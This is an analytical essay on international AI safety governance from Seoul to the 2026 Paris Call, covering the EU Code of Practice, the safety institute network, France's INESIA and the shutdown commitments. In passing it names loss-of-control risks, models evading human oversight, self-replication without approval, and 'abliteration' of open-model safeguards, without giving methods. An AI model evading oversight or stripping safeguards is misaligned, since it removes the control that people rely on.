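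Companies have since weakened some of their firmest promises. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, citing the collective action problem that a company that stops alone may fall behind. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute campaigns on catastrophic risk and several of its reviewers share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out, so its grades call for some caution. Anthropic's policy change doesn't depend on those grades, however, and it concerns a central part of what the companies promised in Seoul.

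The same index ranked Mistral last of nine companies and urged it to publish a full safety framework. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises open models, whose users can build in the safety controls they need. That may be a reasonable complaint about the ranking, but it is a weak excuse for not publishing thresholds. A developer of open models cannot take them back once they are released, so it has more reason than most to decide in advance what it would not release.

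### The European Code

The EU's AI Act, which applies in France, is the nearest thing the country has to an official system of thresholds. It requires providers of models above the 10²⁵ mark to make sure that those models are safe and secure. The Act is vague about how, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) fills in the details. Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chaired the working groups named in its safety chapter. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that do not sign must show in some other way that they comply with the Act.

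The Code covers four severe risks: the kinds of weapons the panel discussed, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The first two correspond closely to the Seoul ministers' examples. For each model, a company must define risk tiers in advance, based on measurable capabilities. At least one tier must be beyond what current models can do, and Zhang and colleagues explain that the company must also estimate when its models might reach that tier. According to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, the aim is to stop companies from deciding what is acceptable just before a release.

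This gives France and other EU members much of the structure that the ministers wanted, and some of the definitions of dangerous capabilities, but no common threshold, since each company chooses its own tiers. Mistral has signed the Code, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, so it may have to give the EU's AI Office the kind of framework that it has not published.

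American states have taken a similar approach. California has required large developers to publish and follow a safety framework since January 2026, and New York will do so from January 2027. The companies write the thresholds in these frameworks themselves.

Zhang and colleagues' June 2026 review of international approaches described the European and American rules and the companies' promises, but no thresholds agreed between governments. The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which six countries and ten companies signed on 9 November 2026, sets no common risk limits either, according to the technology news site The Next Web in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Officials may have exchanged drafts in private, but nobody has publicly put one forward as the proposal that the Seoul ministers had planned.

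Governments have sometimes acted against individual models anyway. The Future of Life Institute reports that the US Commerce Department, citing national security, ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its public release. Thresholds fixed in advance are supposed to make such sudden decisions less necessary.

### Whether it was too early

The governments' best excuse is that the science was not ready. The surveyed experts agreed that the field lacked reliable methods for estimating AI risks and that capability tests had serious limits. In the invented example, one uncertain guess made the pass mark ten times stricter. A government that had announced a precise limit in Paris would have struggled to defend it, and companies might have learned to pass the test without making their models safer.

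Özcan answers that experts in other fields, such as radiology and food safety, agreed on interim limits when experimental data was limited and refined them later. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) likewise argue for "good, not perfect" thresholds, with a margin of safety to allow for uncertainty, in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, published in the month of the summit.

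Ministers could also have discussed two existing texts as a starting point, though neither contained a solution to the measurement problem. In March 2024, two months before Seoul, a group of Western and Chinese scientists had proposed five red lines, including that no AI system should copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and that none should substantially help people to design weapons of mass destruction. Under the second draft of the EU's Code, from December 2024, companies were to state the conditions under which they would not go ahead with a model.

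The state of the science explains why there was no numerical threshold like aviation's, and it would have justified making any limits provisional. It does not explain why there was no discussion paper, which was all the ministers' wording called for. Part of that paper could have been written without better measurement. How large a risk of mass casualties a society should accept is a political question, and ministers are better placed to start answering it than the staff of an AI company.

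## What became of the cooperation on safety

Governments did better on cooperation than on thresholds. In paragraph 1.6, the Seoul ministers planned to share best practices and evaluation datasets and collaborate on testing guidelines. In W2, they looked forward to a finished scientific report before the French summit. A network of institutes took up much of the work planned in paragraph 1.6, and the report came out on time. France took part in both, but its institute published little until December 2026.

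### The network of institutes

Technical experts from nine countries and the EU met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024 to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The United States took the chair. France was a founding member, although it did not yet have an institute. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) explains that France was planning an evaluation programme, to be run by LNE, the national testing laboratory, and Inria, the national computer science institute. LNE had announced its agreement with Inria on 23 May 2024, the day after the ministers issued their statement.

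The International Network of AI Safety Institutes grew out of the leaders' Statement of Intent, but its plans overlap with paragraph 1.6. In its *Mission Statement* (2024), the members plan to build common best practices for testing, and perhaps to run joint tests and share results from their own evaluations, but they do not mention sharing datasets. "As appropriate" or "where appropriate" qualifies all four of their areas of work, much as it did in Seoul.

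On 20 November the members had also issued the closest thing to the guidelines that the ministers wanted. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Joint Statement on Risk Assessment of Advanced AI Systems* (2024) sets out six qualities that a risk assessment should have:

- actionable, so that the result leads to safeguards in proportion to the risk
- transparent about its methods and results, as far as sensitive information allows
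- comprehensive, covering many real-world harms and using several methods
- multistakeholder, drawing on companies, academics, civil society and government
- iterative, with repeat assessments before and after a model's release
- reproducible, so that an independent evaluator can check it

Under the first heading, the members write that assessors could estimate a model's risk against "tolerance levels or thresholds", and that someone can define in advance how much risk to tolerate. They suggest no levels, and each member "retains flexibility" to assess risks in its own way. An assessor willing to tolerate a lot of risk could approve a dangerous model even if the assessment had all six qualities.

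### The joint tests

The network finished its first joint test in time for the San Francisco meeting. Experts from the American and British institutes and Singapore's Digital Trust Centre led the work, which was done on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the test covered general academic knowledge, ability in several languages, and "closed-domain" hallucinations, in which a model invents details that are not in the text it was given. Small differences in method affected the results, as did techniques for optimising the model.

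This finding matters for thresholds because if two institutes can get different scores from the same model, they could disagree about whether it has crossed a shared limit.

The network ran two larger exercises in 2025, and France took part in both. Singapore led the first, in which members tested two open-weight models (models anyone can download) with more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages, including French. They found that the models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The second exercise tested agents and covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks. Members focused more on how to run such tests than on the models' scores.

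These exercises are the kind of cooperation that paragraph 1.6 describes, but none of the three was about chemical or biological weapons, the ministers' first example of a severe risk. Governments have good reasons to keep such tests secret, so the institutes may be doing more together than the public record shows.

In December 2025 the members renamed their group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator. The new name omits the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had already removed from theirs. The network now concentrates on the science of evaluation, which is narrower than the mission it adopted in San Francisco but still covers most of what the ministers planned in paragraph 1.6.

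### France's institute

France inaugurated its own institute, the Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA), on 31 January 2025, ten days before the Paris summit, according to LNE (2025). Campus France says the government formed it by grouping existing bodies, without creating a new legal structure. Its researchers and engineers come from LNE, Inria, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and PEReN, a government centre of expertise on digital regulation. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) and the Directorate General for Enterprise steer it.

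This arrangement let INESIA start with people who already knew the work. LNE says it has specialised in measuring AI systems for more than 15 years and has carried out over 1,500 evaluations. Two specialists interviewed in Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy* say the bodies had been working together on these subjects for over a year before the launch. But most of those bodies have other jobs, and INESIA's capacity depends on how much time and money they give it.

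INESIA's resources are hard to gauge because ANSSI's account of the institute gives neither a budget nor a headcount. The nearest public figure is €13.5 million for a research programme on evaluating the safety and reliability of AI, which Inria launched in September 2026 (LaLIST, *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA*, 2026). The programme is part of France 2030, a state investment plan, and the money is not INESIA's own.

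INESIA had a first roadmap by early 2026, which came up at a hearing of the Assemblée nationale's defence committee. It presented its main results much later, at a scientific conference on 7 December 2026, 22 months after the inauguration. ANSSI's *Retour sur la journée scientifique de l'INESIA* lists four areas of work:

- cybersecurity, where researchers measure how far a model can contribute to an attack on a computer system
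- AI agents, which ANSSI describes in exactly the same words as cybersecurity
- chemical and biological risks, where they measure how much sensitive knowledge a model gives away
- information manipulation, where they measure how models respond to competing narratives in public debate

ANSSI, Inria and PEReN also published a technical report on evaluating AI in cybersecurity.

The work on chemical and biological knowledge corresponds to the Seoul ministers' first example of a severe risk. Their second example, a model that evades human oversight, is not on the list, though the work on agents may touch on it. The ministers also wanted governments to promote credible external evaluations of models developed in their own countries. ANSSI does not say whether INESIA has tested any of Mistral's models.

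France's cooperation with other countries is easier to see in cybersecurity than in tests of frontier models. At the scientific days before the Paris summit, ANSSI presented a risk analysis, *Building trust in AI through a cyber risk approach*, which 19 international partners had co-signed. Its practical guidance deals with attacks on AI systems, but the ministers were more worried about what the systems themselves might do. INESIA's aims for 2027 include closer technical cooperation with the network.

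Boursorama's *La France avance ses pions dans la sécurité de l'IA* (2026) suggests a motive for the new publicity. France is far behind the United States and China in building models, and it hopes that expertise in testing them will give it some influence. That is a respectable reason to fund an institute, and it may be a more lasting one than a non-binding statement.

### The scientific report

Promise W2 has the clearest result. The first full International AI Safety Report came out on 29 January 2025, twelve days before the summit. Its title had changed since Seoul, and the French trade publication Edition Multimédia still lists it under the old one. Yoshua Bengio chaired the group of 96 experts, and 30 countries, including France, nominated members of an advisory panel, as did the UN, the EU and the OECD.

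The governments deserve only part of the credit for the report, because independent experts wrote it and had editorial control. The organisers did less to put it to use. The discussion of it took place in a back room, as RUSI complained in its commentary. The report also could not replace the missing proposals on thresholds, because it did not recommend policies. It set out the evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what could go wrong and how developers might reduce the risks.

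The ministers had also resolved to work together on future reports. Bengio's group issued two shorter updates, in October and November 2025, and a second full report on 3 February 2026, shortly before the next summit, in India.

### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 Macron hosted a meeting on the safety of advanced AI at the Élysée Palace. About 50 people took part in person or by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. They agreed on a declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which is much closer to the Seoul Ministerial Statement than anything France issued in February 2025.

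The change of course came late. On 21 September, leaders from more than 20 countries called for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI systems, but France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. This is probably the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" that the Paris Call cited with approval seven weeks later.

The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists earlier efforts that it builds on. The list includes the companies' Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul, but not the Ministerial Statement or the 2025 Paris summit.

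The signatories make three main commitments. Policymakers, researchers and developers will establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The risks named are cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and loss of control. Loss of control is a notable addition for France, because early in 2025 Macron's envoy Anne Bouverot had seen no evidence that AI might escape human control. The signatories also agree to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could hold testing protocols and benchmarking tools. Paragraph 1.6 had called for something very similar two and a half years earlier, and the renewed promise suggests that the network had not yet finished this work.

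The second commitment, on accountability, includes a promise of "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have set or recognised, with independent evaluation by third parties. This is firmer than anything the ministers wrote about safety in Seoul, but it has force only where a national authority has adopted such standards. Policymakers also recognise that the law needs to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders.

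Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They also commit to supporting evaluation by qualified outsiders, but limit this twice in the same sentence, with "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let outsiders test its models could argue that such testing is not part of its existing practices.

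The promise on shutdown mechanisms has fewer qualifiers. Developers commit to having a way to restrict, pause or shut down the models "within their control", including during training and internal use. This excludes copies of open models, such as Mistral's, that other people have downloaded. The signatories acknowledge a related danger, "abliteration", in which a user alters an open model to remove its safeguards. They say it is important to address this while preserving the benefits of open models, but do not say how.

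A more serious gap is that the Paris Call requires developers to have an off switch but does not specify when they should use it. A threshold would define that point. The companies had partly addressed this in Seoul by promising not to go ahead if the risks were too high. The Call does not repeat that promise or set common risk limits.

The third commitment is to share information and give early warning of incidents. The signatories want to classify incidents the same way and report serious ones quickly, both to governments and between companies. Much of this wording is tentative. They "recognize the value" of stronger reporting arrangements and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Policymakers go further on whistleblowers, committing to offer secure channels for employees to raise concerns without retaliation.

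### Who signed

Accounts of the signatories differ. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, for The Next Web, counted six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), an official copy dated 10 November, lists nine countries and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and omits the Japanese company Sakana AI. The Dutch list is probably the better guide to which countries signed because it comes from a signatory government, although Stanciuc's article came out later the same day.

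Even the longer list of signatories includes only five of the 27 countries that backed the Seoul Ministerial Statement: Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting, but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either. A common framework for frontier models would therefore begin without the governments of the two countries that lead in building them, though OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft have signed.

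### Macron and his critics

Macron argued for the declaration in a post on X. He wrote that AI is advancing very quickly and that "this poses real risks to our collective security" (as translated in Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*), so developing it has to include anticipating and controlling its risks. He said that the participants shared this view and had all made commitments at the meeting on three priorities: independent and public evaluation, sharing alerts, and making developers responsible.

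"All" is an exaggeration, because the United States attended the meeting and did not sign. Macron also left out the qualifiers on independent evaluation. But his point that governments and companies need to act together is a reasonable defence of a voluntary text. Governments have little chance of comparing evaluations or learning about incidents inside a company unless developers cooperate, and the Call at least has nine governments and several leading developers endorsing the same list of tasks.

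Stanciuc reports that the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA), a safety group based in Paris, said the Call lacks teeth. The group had wanted something stricter for some time. *The time for AI self-regulation is over* (Pillay, 2025) describes how CeSIA's executive director, Charbel-Raphaël Ségerie, promoted the Global Call for AI Red Lines, which seeks an international agreement to ban or strictly limit the most dangerous AI behaviours and uses.

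The text largely supports CeSIA's view. It sets no penalties or deadlines, and it appoints no one to check whether the signatories keep their promises. The Seoul ministers had at least tied their proposals on thresholds to the next summit, so people could see when they were late. No one will be able to tell whether the common framework is late unless the signatories set a date for it.
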